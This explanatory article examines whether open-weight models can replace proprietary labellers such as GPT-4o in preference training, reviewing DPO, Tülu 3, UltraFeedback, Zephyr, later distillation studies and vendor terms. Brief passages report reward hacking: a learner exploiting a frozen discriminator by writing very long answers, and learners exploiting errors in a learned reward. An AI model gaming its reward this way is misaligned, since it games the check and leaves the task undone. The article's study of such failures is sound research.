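# Can open-weight models replace proprietary labellers in AI alignment?

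## What is a labeller model, and why were closed ones used?

A labeller model is a language model that judges the answers of other language models. It reads a prompt with two or more responses and scores them or picks the better one. Developers use these judgments to train another model, the learner. Papers also call the labeller a judge, a critic or an annotator. The purpose is alignment, which in this literature means getting a model to respond as its users and developers want, for example by being helpful and truthful and by refusing some requests.

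From 2023 onward, many open projects took their labels from closed models, which outsiders can reach only through the owner's service. The usual examples are OpenAI's GPT-4, its image-reading version GPT-4V and the later GPT-4o. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, even if its developer hasn't published the training data. Whether open-weight models can take over the labelling depends a good deal on how the labels are used in training.

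### From a pretrained model to an aligned one

Training starts by teaching a network to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus. The resulting pretrained model has learned a lot but doesn't reliably answer questions well. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the example of a coding assistant. It should understand common programming mistakes in order to correct them, but it should write code like the rare good code in its training data, not the typical code.

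Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual next step. The developer collects prompts with good responses and trains the model to reproduce the responses. SFT adjusts the model to raise $\log \pi(y \mid x)$ over the collected examples, where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a response and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model assigns to $y$ given $x$. This teaches the model to answer in the right form, but someone has to write every good response, and the examples include no bad responses marked as bad.

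Judging is often easier than writing, as Rafailov and colleagues point out, and that is the attraction of preference data. A preference pair consists of one prompt, a chosen response $y_w$ (the winner) and a rejected response $y_l$ (the loser). To learn from such pairs, a developer needs some assumption that links the verdicts to underlying quality. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which supposes that every response has a hidden reward $r(x, y)$. For two responses to the same prompt, $y_1$ with reward $r_1$ and $y_2$ with reward $r_2$, the probability that the first one wins is

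$$P(\text{first wins}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A reward lead of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Only the difference in rewards matters, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change these probabilities.

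Older pipelines used this assumption to train a separate reward model on the pairs. They then trained the learner with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for high scores from the reward model and penalizing it for drifting too far from its starting point. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people supply the verdicts, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when a model does.

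Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues begin with a known result: for any reward function, one can write down the model that best trades reward against drift. They turn that formula around, so that it expresses the reward in terms of the model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\,\log Z(x) + \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\big].$$

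The awkward term is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response to the prompt, which is too expensive to compute. Since it depends on the prompt alone, it is the same for both responses in a pair, and it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one reward from the other. What remains needs only one quantity for each response, its log-ratio $s(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The loss on a single preference pair is then

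$$\text{DPO loss} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\big),$$

and training minimises its average over all the pairs.

In these formulas, $\pi_\theta$ is the learner and $\theta$ its adjustable parameters. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the learner after SFT. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the learner close to the reference model. The log-ratio $s(y)$ measures how much more or less likely a response $y$ has become since this stage of training began.

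Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1. At the start, the learner and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are zero, the predicted chance that the chosen response wins is 50%, and the loss is 0.69. If training then raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 5 and lowers that of the rejected response by 5, the difference between the log-ratios is 10. Multiplying by $\beta$ gives 1, so the predicted chance rises to 73% and the loss falls to 0.31. The pair also has less influence on further training, because DPO weights each pair by how wrong the learner's prediction still is.

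The labeller affects this loss only by deciding which response is marked $w$ and which is marked $l$. It contributes no text, and the loss treats a slight preference the same as a strong one.

### Three jobs for an outside model

A stronger model can help train a weaker one in several ways, which discussions of "using GPT-4 data" tend to conflate. As a demonstration teacher, it writes responses for the weaker model to imitate during SFT. As a generator, it writes some of the candidate responses that go into preference pairs. As a labeller, it ranks candidates, whatever their source. All of these are forms of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, whether responses or judgments.

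One model is often used for several of these jobs, so a project can replace its closed labeller and still depend on closed models elsewhere. For example, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) used closed models in several roles for Tülu 3, a family of models it released in November 2024. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) kept existing SFT responses if a person or a frontier model had written them, and used GPT-4o to write new ones where the originals were missing or came from a weaker model. GPT-4o was also the labeller. For new coding data, the demonstration teacher was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Ai2's announcement.

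### One pipeline in full: Tülu 3

Ai2 built Tülu 3 on Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and published the data, code and recipe. The preference stage came after supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

Lambert and colleagues gathered prompts, some already used in the learner's SFT and some new. For each prompt, they randomly chose four models from a pool of 22 open and proprietary ones and collected a response from each. For some prompts, they made sure that one of the compared responses came from the learner itself after SFT. Researchers call such responses on-policy, and in Ai2's tests a mix that included them gave better results than one with only other models' responses.

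GPT-4o then rated every response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The response with the highest unweighted average became the chosen one, and the rejected one was picked at random from the lower-scoring responses.

Take the prompt "Explain in exactly three sentences why the sky is blue", with ratings invented for the purpose:

| Response | Helpfulness | Instruction following | Honesty | Truthfulness | Mean |
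|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: large open-weight model, correct, three sentences | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.75 |
| B: closed model, correct, but five sentences | 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.25 |
| C: the learner, three sentences, a little muddled | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 |
| D: small open-weight model, "the sky reflects the sea" | 2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2.50 |

Response A is the chosen one, and the rejected one is drawn from B, C and D with equal chance. If C is drawn, the training set gains the triple (prompt, A, C), and the sixteen ratings are not used again. D is a far worse answer than C, but drawing it would have given DPO the same kind of label. Averaging the ratings also hides specific failures, so without A in the pool, B would have been chosen despite breaking the one explicit instruction in the prompt.

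The losing response is drawn at random instead of always being the worst one. Zephyr, an earlier project with the same rule, explained that random selection adds variety and makes the learner's task harder.

The final mix for the 8-billion-parameter learner held 271,409 pairs, not all of which came from GPT-4o's ratings. For 19,890 of them, GPT-4o rewrote a prompt to relax one of its constraints, and the answer to the looser prompt became the rejected answer to the original. The way Ai2 built these pairs determined which answer was rejected, without any scoring.

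Ai2 trained on this mix with a variant of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the length of the response, with $\beta = 5$. Human and model judges both tend to favour long answers, and the division is meant to reduce that bias. This stage took ten hours on eight Nvidia H100 processors and raised the 8B learner's average over Ai2's development benchmarks from 60.6 to 64.7, with most of the change in a few areas. The score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 31.5 to 42.0, while the safety average fell from 93.1 to 87.2.

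In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) estimate that the GPT-4o annotation cost about $10,000. GPT-4o rated roughly 250,000 pairs, so the cost was about four cents per pair, or about a quarter of a cent per rating.

### How GPT-4 became the usual labeller

Tülu 3 took most of this design from UltraFeedback, a dataset from October 2023. Anthropic had already coined the term RLAIF in its work on Constitutional AI, where a model judged responses against written principles. The large companies routinely trained on preferences, but open projects mostly did not. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, attributed this to human preference datasets being small or confined to a few tasks, because human annotators are slow, expensive and limited in what they know.

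The UltraFeedback dataset contains 63,967 instructions, each with four responses drawn from a pool of 17 models and scored by GPT-4. Much of the work went into making GPT-4's scoring more consistent. The researchers split quality into four aspects, which Tülu 3 later used, and defined each score from 1 to 5. They showed GPT-4 all four responses at once so that it would apply the same standard to each, and required a written rationale with every score. The dataset yields about 340,000 pairs, while the largest human-labelled dataset in their comparison has 118,263.

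They also checked GPT-4 against people. Three students compared 400 pairs of responses, with ties allowed, so random guessing would produce agreement about a third of the time. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time on average, while the students agreed with one another between 54.7% and 58.1% of the time. By that measure GPT-4 could stand in for a student as well as another student could, though this is an easy standard to meet when the students agree so little among themselves. GPT-4 did worse on reasoning tasks. The students' verdicts there closely matched the correct answers worked out by an expert, while GPT-4 judged too few comparisons to be ties and too many to be losses for the authors' model.

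*Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023), a project at the AI company Hugging Face, appeared the same month and showed that such data could be used with little computing time and no human annotation. The team fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Mistral 7B on dialogues that GPT-3.5 had written, then ran DPO on UltraFeedback's GPT-4 labels. Training runs typically took two to four hours on 16 processors. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades a model's answers to two-turn questions from 1 to 10, Zephyr scored 7.34. Llama2-Chat-70B, which is ten times the size and was trained on a large and costly body of human feedback, scored 6.86.

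Their ablation, a test that removes or swaps steps one at a time, is more informative than the headline:

| Training of Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | Win rate on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with no SFT first | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT only | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT, then more SFT on the top-rated responses | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| SFT, then DPO on the pairs | 7.00 | 86.1% |

In the third row, the learner is trained on GPT-4's top-rated responses as demonstrations and does not improve. In the fourth, it is trained on the same responses paired with worse ones and improves on MT-Bench, though the AlpacaEval gain is within the noise. So the comparison was the useful part of the label. However, GPT-4 graded both benchmarks, and Tunstall and colleagues warn that it tends to score models distilled from it higher. They also did not address safety.

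Li, Xie and colleagues (2024) extended the method to images in *VLFeedback*. They assembled 82,400 instructions about images, sampled at least four responses to each from a pool of 12 models, and asked GPT-4V to rate the responses for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethical problems. On 200 sampled comparisons, GPT-4V agreed with people 76% of the time, as often as people agreed with each other. Training the 7B model Qwen-VL-Chat on these labels with DPO produced Silkie, which beat the original model on every benchmark they tried.

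GPT-4V was also one of the models generating answers, so Li and colleagues could test whether its answers or its judgments helped more. Training Qwen-VL-Chat to imitate GPT-4V's answers worked very well on general perception and slightly beat Silkie on one broad test, MM-Vet (50.7 against 49.9, from a base of 45.7). But it lowered performance on two visual reasoning benchmarks where Silkie improved. The team also tried DPO with GPT-4V's answer always marked as the winner, without any judging. This lowered the perception score from 1439 to 1210, because the model picked up GPT-4V's detailed style and stopped following instructions about output format. In this experiment, GPT-4V's judgments gave a more even improvement than its answers did.

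### Why not people, and why not open models?

The most obvious reason to replace human annotators was price. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimates that labelling one pair of summaries costs six cents with a model and 67 cents with a person, excluding the cost of training annotators and setting up the model. Li and colleagues paid $0.004 per image instruction to use GPT-4V, which they estimated was about a forty-fifth of the human price. At 67 cents each, human labels for the roughly 250,000 pairs that GPT-4o rated for Tülu 3 would have cost around $170,000, and many of those responses would have taken longer to read than a summary. A cost like that can decide whether a university group runs an experiment at all. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that cheap AI labels opened the field to people who could not afford human ones.

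Consistency was another reason to use a model. For *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a system that simulates human feedback for research, the developers tested 34 crowdworkers and kept only the 16 who agreed with them more than 70% of the time. The textbook describes human data as "high-noise and low-bias". A single model applying a single rubric tends to be less noisy but more biased, because it repeats its mistakes across the entire dataset. Cui and colleagues list some likely biases, such as favouring certain answer positions, lengths and styles. A statistical survey with the same title as the textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes AI feedback as replacing the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with the probability that a model does. The result then depends on how close the two probabilities are and how the difference affects the model being trained.

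In 2023, researchers used closed labellers mostly because they were stronger. Cui and colleagues chose AI feedback partly on the premise that it improves as the labeller becomes more capable, and GPT-4 was well ahead of any model researchers could download. By the time of Tülu 3, the reasons had become more practical. Lambert and colleagues say they picked GPT-4o for its ease of use, its price per request and the speed of OpenAI's batch service, although an open-weight labeller had come very close to it in their own trial. Renting a closed model also spares a small team the hardware that a very large open-weight one needs, but it leaves the team dependent on whatever terms the owner sets.

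### Two gaps

The labeller-learner gap is how much more capable the labeller is than the model trained on its labels. The open-closed gap is how much more capable the best closed models are than the best open-weight ones. In 2023 both gaps were wide and GPT-4 was at the top of both, so they were easy to confuse.

Zephyr's figures allow a rough measurement of both on the same scale. GPT-4 scored 8.99 on MT-Bench and the learner, after SFT, 6.64, which makes a labeller-learner gap of 2.35 points. The best open-weight model in the same comparison, WizardLM 70B, scored 7.71, which makes an open-closed gap of 1.28. (These are scores for chatting, with GPT-4 as the grader, so they stand in only loosely for skill at labelling.)

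The labeller-learner gap and the open-closed gap can vary separately. An 8B learner trained on labels from a 405B open-weight model has a wide labeller-learner gap, though no closed model did any of the labelling. If a developer's learner is already the best open-weight model, only a closed model can be a stronger labeller, and the labeller-learner gap can be no wider than the open-closed gap. Ai2 was close to this position when it scaled the Tülu 3 recipe up to a 405B learner, which averaged 76.3 after SFT, excluding safety tests, against 80.5 for a November 2024 version of GPT-4o.

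## Why does a stronger labeller help, and why does the gain shrink?

Training on many thousands of preference labels moves the learner towards the responses the labeller would pick, so the learner acquires some of the labeller's judgment. The gain depends on how good the learner's earlier teachers were. A good labeller can correct many habits in a learner that has only imitated a mediocre model, but it has little to correct in one whose earlier teachers were equally good.

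In *RLAIF-V*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call labelling by closed models "a temporary solution for bridging the performance gap". They work on models that read images as well as text, but the argument is general. A closed labeller narrows the gap by passing on its own capability to the learner. The method can't help once the learner has caught up, or when a developer has no stronger model to use. They add that, meanwhile, the open community doesn't learn how to get good labels from models about as capable as the learner.

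Yu and colleagues offer this as motivation for their method but don't test it separately. The best-known evidence on this point comes from an earlier experiment that compared a strong model's labels with its demonstrations.

### Copying GPT-4 or learning from its verdicts

Much open work in 2023 followed Zephyr in using GPT-3.5 demonstrations and GPT-4 labels. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) suspected that the labels looked so useful because the demonstrations were so weak.

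The experiment used about 46,000 single-turn prompts from ShareGPT, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations that came with GPT-3.5's answers. GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude also answered these prompts, which gave three possible teachers to supply demonstrations. The learners were pretrained open-weight models of the time, from the Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek families.

Some learners did SFT on all the prompts and got no labels. Others did SFT on 10% of the prompts and then DPO on the remaining 90%, with GPT-4 or Claude as the labeller. The 10% figure came from a trial with Llama 7B, in which SFT on all the prompts did barely better than SFT on 10% of them. Each preference pair had one response from the demonstration teacher and one from the learner. Developers more often take both from the learner, but Sharma and colleagues found that the mixed pairs worked better, and they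 wanted feedback to perform as well as it could.

They measured the results on AlpacaEval. An evaluator model compares the learner's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, and the learner's score is the percentage of comparisons it wins. The labeller also served as the evaluator, with the same prompt wording in both jobs. With GPT-4 in that role, the results were:

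| Demonstrations | Labels | Result on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, all prompts | none | the baseline |
| GPT-3.5, 10% of prompts | GPT-4, 90% of prompts | often more than 10 points above the baseline |
| GPT-4, all prompts | none | equal to or better than the row above, for every learner |
| GPT-4, 10% of prompts | GPT-4, 90% of prompts | little or no better than imitating GPT-4 on all prompts |

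Sharma and colleagues attribute virtually all of the benefit of feedback to the mismatch between a weak teacher, which supplies the demonstrations, and a strong labeller. When GPT-4 also supplied the demonstrations, its labels added almost nothing. Experiments with Claude as teacher and labeller gave the same pattern.

In the conference version of the paper, Sharma and colleagues checked whether DPO was to blame by running the older method, with a separate reward model and reinforcement learning, on Mistral 7B. The reward model correctly predicted 84% of GPT-4's held-out verdicts. The best of five training settings added 3.4 points, against 14.4 for DPO, and fell about 20 points short of plain imitation of GPT-4. They suspect that their small computing budget limited the older method, so this is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general. It does rule out the idea that DPO was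 wasting good labels that the older method would easily have used.

The result fits awkwardly with the usual argument for preference data, which is that judging is easier than writing. This is true of people, who may put little effort into writing thousands of detailed answers but still prefer a detailed answer when they see one. Human preferences can therefore improve a model that has imitated human demonstrations, which Sharma and colleagues don't dispute. But a language model writes a careful answer as easily as a careless one, and comparing two answers can take more computation than writing one, because the model has to read the prompt and both answers. In both the human case and the GPT-3.5 case, labels help when the judge's standards are higher than the quality of the demonstrations.

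### Swapping the pairs

Unlike the other learners, Llama 7B gained little from GPT-4's labels even after training on GPT-3.5 demonstrations. Either its own responses were too poor to make informative pairs, or it couldn't make much use of feedback. To distinguish between these explanations, Sharma and colleagues swapped the data, training Llama 7B on pairs containing Mistral 7B's responses and Mistral 7B on pairs containing Llama 7B's.

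| Whose responses were in the pairs | Win rate with Llama 7B as learner | Win rate with Mistral 7B as learner |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B's | 45.0% | 68.5% |
| Mistral 7B's | 47.6% | 71.1% |

With the same labeller throughout, changing the preference pairs moved the win rate by 2.6 points, about the size of the statistical error on such a difference, while changing the model being trained moved it by 23.5 points. Mistral 7B did nearly as well when trained on Llama's responses as on its own, and Llama 7B barely gained from Mistral's better ones. Sharma and colleagues infer that how much preference training can improve a model depends heavily on its pretraining. They list two conditions for feedback to beat SFT by much: a strong enough base model and a mismatch between the demonstration teacher and the labeller.

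### A hundred possible answers

Sharma and colleagues use a bandit problem to illustrate one possible reason why imitation beats DPO, even though DPO trains the learner directly on the preferences that the test measures. A bandit problem is a choice among a fixed set of actions, each with its own reward. Here the 100 actions stand for all the possible answers to a prompt, ranked from worst to best. The teacher's answers cluster around the 80th percentile and the learner's around the 40th.

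The imitating learner fits itself to 500,000 answers drawn from the teacher. For the feedback learner, they draw 500,000 pairs of the learner's own answers and label each pair by the true reward, so the labeller never makes a mistake. They fit a reward $r(a)$ to those labels with the Bradley-Terry model and compute the learner that best trades reward against drift:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a) \propto \pi_{\text{learner}}(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}, \qquad \beta = 0.1.$$

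The feedback learner improves, but it still ends up well below the imitator, even with a perfect labeller.

The formula multiplies the learner's existing probability for each answer by an exponential of the reward divided by $\beta$. As an invented example, suppose the learner's answers form a bell curve centred on answer 40 with a standard deviation of 5, and the reward rises by 0.025 with each step up the ranking. Dividing by $\beta$ gives an exponent that grows by 0.25 per step. Multiplying a bell curve by such an exponential keeps its width and shifts its centre by $0.25 \times 5^2 = 6.25$. The learner moves from 40 to about 46, while the imitator ends up at 80.

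Before training, this learner produces answer 80 about $10^{-14}$ times as often as answer 40. The reward difference between them is 1.0, so training multiplies that ratio by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, which leaves answer 80 billions of times less likely than answer 40. The labeller never sees answer 80, because the best of the million answers in the 500,000 pairs will usually be near 64. A smaller $\beta$ would change the learner more. At $\beta = 0.02$ the centre would in theory move to 71, but no pair contains answers that good, so the fitted reward there is a guess. Sharma and colleagues make the same point in general terms, that the learner starts to exploit the errors in the learned reward as $\beta$ falls.

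If the learner starts at 75, then by the same formula feedback takes it to about 81, past the teacher, while imitation still stops at 80. About one in six of this learner's own answers already ranks above 80, so the labeller can pick out answers better than the teacher's typical one. Sharma and colleagues likewise say that feedback can beat imitation if the learner's samples include answers better than the teacher's and the labels are accurate. They add that feedback tends to produce a narrower spread of answers than imitation. This matters more when scoring by average reward, because a few terrible answers drag down the average, than when counting wins, because a terrible answer loses only one comparison.

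### What the 2024 experiment leaves open

GPT-4 was both labeller and evaluator, which could have biased the results in either direction. DPO trains a learner towards GPT-4's preferences, which the test then measures, so the setup should have favoured feedback. This bias, which Sharma and colleagues stress, makes imitation's success more surprising. But GPT-4 also tends to give higher scores to models distilled from it, as Tunstall and colleagues warned about Zephyr, and a learner that copies GPT-4's answers picks up its style more thoroughly than one that receives only its judgements. The experiment had no human graders, so it is hard to say which bias was larger.

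The bandit is also a poor match for the experiment it was meant to explain. Its labelled pairs come only from the learner, whereas each pair in the experiment included one response from the demonstration teacher. When GPT-4 was both teacher and labeller, every pair contained a GPT-4 answer, so a shortage of good answers can't explain why the labels added so little. It is more likely that the labels were redundant. GPT-4 presumably preferred its own answer to that of a 7-billion-parameter learner nearly every time, so the learner could get little from the labels that it wouldn't get from imitating GPT-4's answers.

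For anyone hoping to use open-weight labellers, the most important limit of this experiment is that it didn't test a labeller and learner of similar strength, the situation Yu and colleagues had in mind. Sharma and colleagues used a demonstration teacher as strong as the labeller, but that labeller, GPT-4, was still far stronger than any of the learners. The experiment therefore shows that a much stronger labeller may add nothing when an equally strong teacher has already supplied demonstrations. It also measured only how well models follow instructions. The conference version notes that alignment has wider aims and that AI feedback could still be a cheap way to instil safe behaviour.

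### Stronger learners

In 2023, learners were raw pretrained models that could gain a lot from copying almost any competent assistant. Later learners start from a better position, so they gain much less from imitation.

Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, worked with open-weight models that their developers had already tuned to follow instructions. They collected GPT-5-Chat's answers to 200,000 prompts and used them in two ways. One set of learners simply imitated the answers. The other set, after a short warm-up of imitation, trained by reinforcement learning on their own answers. The reward came from a discriminator, a second network that started as a copy of the learner and kept learning to tell GPT-5-Chat's answers from the learner's. GPT-4o scored the results on held-out chat prompts, where GPT-5-Chat itself got 51.7:

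| Learner | Before | After imitation | After feedback on its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |

The gains from imitation and feedback both tend to shrink as the starting score rises, but imitation's shrinks faster, from 3.6 points for the weakest learner to about half a point for the two strongest. On three other sets of prompts, imitation added little and sometimes did harm. On one of them, imitation lowered Qwen2.5 14B's score from 49.1 to 48.2, while feedback raised it to 50.4. In almost every match-up, human annotators preferred the feedback-trained model to the imitator more than half the time. Chi and colleagues found that the imitators shared more of GPT-5-Chat's exact word sequences but scored lower,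 which suggests they were memorising its phrasing.

This reverses the 2024 ranking, but it doesn't show that closed labellers are valuable, because GPT-5-Chat labelled nothing. Chi and colleagues derived all the feedback from its demonstrations. They also found that such feedback becomes unreliable if the discriminator isn't updated alongside the learner. With a frozen discriminator, the learner learned to exploit a loophole after about 300 training steps and began writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens (a token is a short chunk of text, often a word).

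*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a design closer to Sharma's but a sharply different outcome. It used one open-weight model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, as both demonstration teacher and labeller to train the much smaller Qwen3-4B on maths problems. Across four sets of competition problems, the learner began at 15.6% correct. Imitating the larger model's solutions took it to 17.3%, and feedback from the larger model took it to 45.9%. The larger model itself scored 56.5%.

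The feedback was much more detailed than a preference label. For each problem, the larger model read four of its own solutions and eight attempts by the learner, then wrote a weighted checklist of yes-or-no criteria. It checked each attempt against the list without seeing where the attempt came from. The reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Reinforcement learning then made high-scoring attempts more likely, and the learner produced a new batch.

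One problem was to find when 2024 divides $n^3 + 3n^2 + 2n + 1$. It never does, because the first three terms factor into $n(n+1)(n+2)$, which is always even, so the whole sum is odd. One attempt had the factors but not the parity argument, and another had an invented derivation and a guessed answer. Their checklist scores were 0.77 and 0.23. With a single overall score, they received 0.70 and 0.55, which put the fluent guess much closer to the partial solution.

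The bandit suggests why feedback did so well here. Qwen3-4B has an optional thinking mode, in which it writes out long reasoning before answering. Hong and colleagues turned this mode off, but with it on, the untrained learner already solves 53.0% of the same problems. It could probably already produce good solutions, and the feedback mainly had to make them more common. The 2023 learners did not have this unused ability.

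Hong and colleagues also ran the experiment with GPT-5.2, a closed model, in place of the open one. They did it with the thinking mode off and again with it on, which gives the nearest thing to a direct measurement of how the gain changes as a learner approaches its labeller. Averaged over the four sets of problems, the percentages correct were:

| Thinking mode | Learner before training | GPT-5.2 gives one overall score | GPT-5.2 writes and applies checklists | GPT-5.2 itself |
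|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 15.6 | 46.7 | 49.3 | 62.3 |
| On | 53.0 | 57.0 | 59.4 | 62.3 |

With plain scores, the gain fell from 31 points to 4, largely because the gap to GPT-5.2 had shrunk from 47 points to 9. But plain scores also closed a smaller share of the gap, 43% instead of two-thirds, while checklists closed roughly 70% both times. The exact shares are unreliable because the sets are small (one has only 30 problems). Still, this is the pattern one would expect if a closed labeller is a temporary fix, and it suggests that a labeller that spells out its reasons stays useful for longer than one that only gives a grade.

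A wide gap between labeller and learner doesn't guarantee a gain either. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-5.2 scored 78.7% and the learner, with thinking off, scored 35.7%. Training on GPT-5.2's scores raised the learner to 36.3%, and the checklists raised it to 36.5%. Feedback can make a sound line of reasoning more frequent if the learner sometimes finds it, but it is a poor way to teach missing knowledge, such as chemistry.

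### Good answers that the learner can't reach

In Sharma's bandit, the labelled pairs contain no excellent answers, but a developer could add some from outside. Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter (2026) tested this in *Don't Discard Your Rollouts*. They took the attempts that larger models had made while training by reinforcement learning on maths and Python problems, with 16 attempts at each problem. An automatic checker had marked every attempt right or wrong, so the labels didn't depend on any model's judgement. They paired right attempts with wrong ones and trained five smaller learners on the pairs with DPO.

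The stronger learners improved and the weaker ones collapsed. The failures occurred where the learner assigned the lowest probability to the chosen responses. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the DPO loss. Every log-ratio starts at zero, however unlikely the response. When both responses are very unlikely under the learner, early updates can push the log-ratios to very large positive or negative values. The predicted chance that the chosen response wins is then close to 0 or 1, and learning can stall before the model learns what distinguishes the two responses.

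The remedy was to start with demonstrations. The learner first imitates correct solutions to the easiest problems, which the larger model always solved, and then trains on pairs from problems that the larger model solved only some of the time. On average, this two-stage recipe performed about as well as the standard method of imitating fresh solutions from the finished larger model. The lesson from the bandit therefore still holds in a modified form. Accurate labels and good answers aren't enough if the answers are too different from the learner's own, but demonstrations can reduce that difference. Because imitation and feedback help at different stages, it is a little misleading to compare them as simple alternatives.

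### Where a labeller's advantage can come from

The bandit assumes a labeller that knows the true ranking of every answer, but real labellers make more mistakes as answers get harder to tell apart. Suppose a labeller ranks answers correctly up to the 80th percentile and can only guess above it. The reward that a developer fits to its labels is then flat above that point. A learner at the 40th percentile gets the full benefit, a learner at the 75th gets some, and a learner at the 90th gets none. This is the most natural explanation of why the gain shrinks as the learner catches up with the labeller, and it implies that how well the labeller judges matters more than how well it writes.

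A model can be a better judge than writer. *Position* (2026), a paper on training language models to be consistent with themselves, states that a model can improve by judging its own output only if good behaviour is easier to verify than to generate. Sharma and colleagues doubted that this holds, citing evidence that language models are often better at producing answers than at telling good ones from bad. Which is easier surely varies by task. A proof is easier to check than to find, while a wrong date in a biography is hard to spot without knowing the right one.

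Some recent methods don't require the feedback model to know more than the learner. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weaker model comments on a stronger model's answers without giving the correct answer or a preference. The stronger model reads the comments and teaches a copy of itself that can't see them. The premise is that a comment only has to help the stronger model use what it already knows.

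The labeller can also have better information than the learner. *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks* (Huang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) used one model, Qwen2.5-7B, to write questions, answer them and grade the answers. The model could see a source document, such as a medical article, when it wrote the questions and grading criteria, but not when it answered. On ArenaHard, which measures how often a model's answers to general requests beat GPT-4's, DPO on the resulting pairs raised the instruction-tuned version of the model from 50.1% to 53.8%. SFT on answers the model had written with the document in view lowered the score from 50.1% to 45.9%.

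Giving the same labeller more information also improved results. *HealthBench* grades answers to medical questions against criteria from human experts, and *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) reports scores on it for several ways of training a model. A model trained to imitate expert answers scored 20.4%. Training with a judge that gave each response a single rating raised the score to 23.9%, or 31.7% when the judge also saw a reference answer. Detailed criteria derived from reference answers gave 35.9%, slightly more than criteria that people wrote (34.8%).

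Huang and colleagues' gains were modest, about 1 to 5 points depending on the task. Another closed model, GPT-4.1-mini, graded three of their four benchmarks.

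## Can a lab rely on access to a closed labeller?

A closed labeller may be risky to build on even if a model could still learn a lot from its labels. The lab needs the owner's permission to train on those labels, and it needs the labeller to stay available and judge consistently across batches. In 2026, owners enforced their rules more visibly than before, and a US government order took one leading model offline for nearly three weeks.

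### What the contracts allow

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid customers to build rivals with their models. The rules for businesses and developers are in the Services Agreement from OpenAI, in Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and in Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*. Customers may not:

- "use Output to develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services" (OpenAI, May 2025 version);
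- use Claude "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models" without Anthropic's express approval (November 2026);
- "use the Services to develop models that compete with the Services" (Google, April 2025 version).

The OpenAI and Google texts are older, but the rules appear to still apply. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, still refer business customers to the Services Agreement and add no separate rule on training. In May 2026, ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, still listed competitive model development among the uses of Gemini that Google forbids.

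On a plain reading, a lab can't get round the clauses by collecting preference labels instead of answers, even though a label contains almost none of the labeller's own text. OpenAI defines output as whatever its service returns in response to an input, which includes a verdict of "A". Anthropic and Google restrict what a customer may use the service for, whatever it returns.

Whether a given learner "competes" is harder to settle. OpenAI's agreement doesn't define the word, and Anthropic's help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* gives only examples. Anthropic's customers may train tools for tasks such as sentiment analysis, summarisation or sorting content, but not general-purpose chatbots or models for open-ended text generation. Most learners in alignment research, Tülu 3 included, are general assistants, so a lab that wants Claude to label for one needs written permission.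 The page also forbids "using Outputs as training targets for models", which is hard to reconcile with allowing a sentiment classifier, since a classifier trained on Claude's labels has those labels as its targets.

OpenAI makes an exception for models that mainly classify or organise data, as long as the customer doesn't distribute or sell them. A reward model trained on GPT-4o's verdicts and kept in-house might qualify, because it only scores text. But if the lab then used that reward model to train a chatbot, it would again be using OpenAI's output, indirectly, to develop a possible competitor. A lab that published the reward model's weights would lose the exception.

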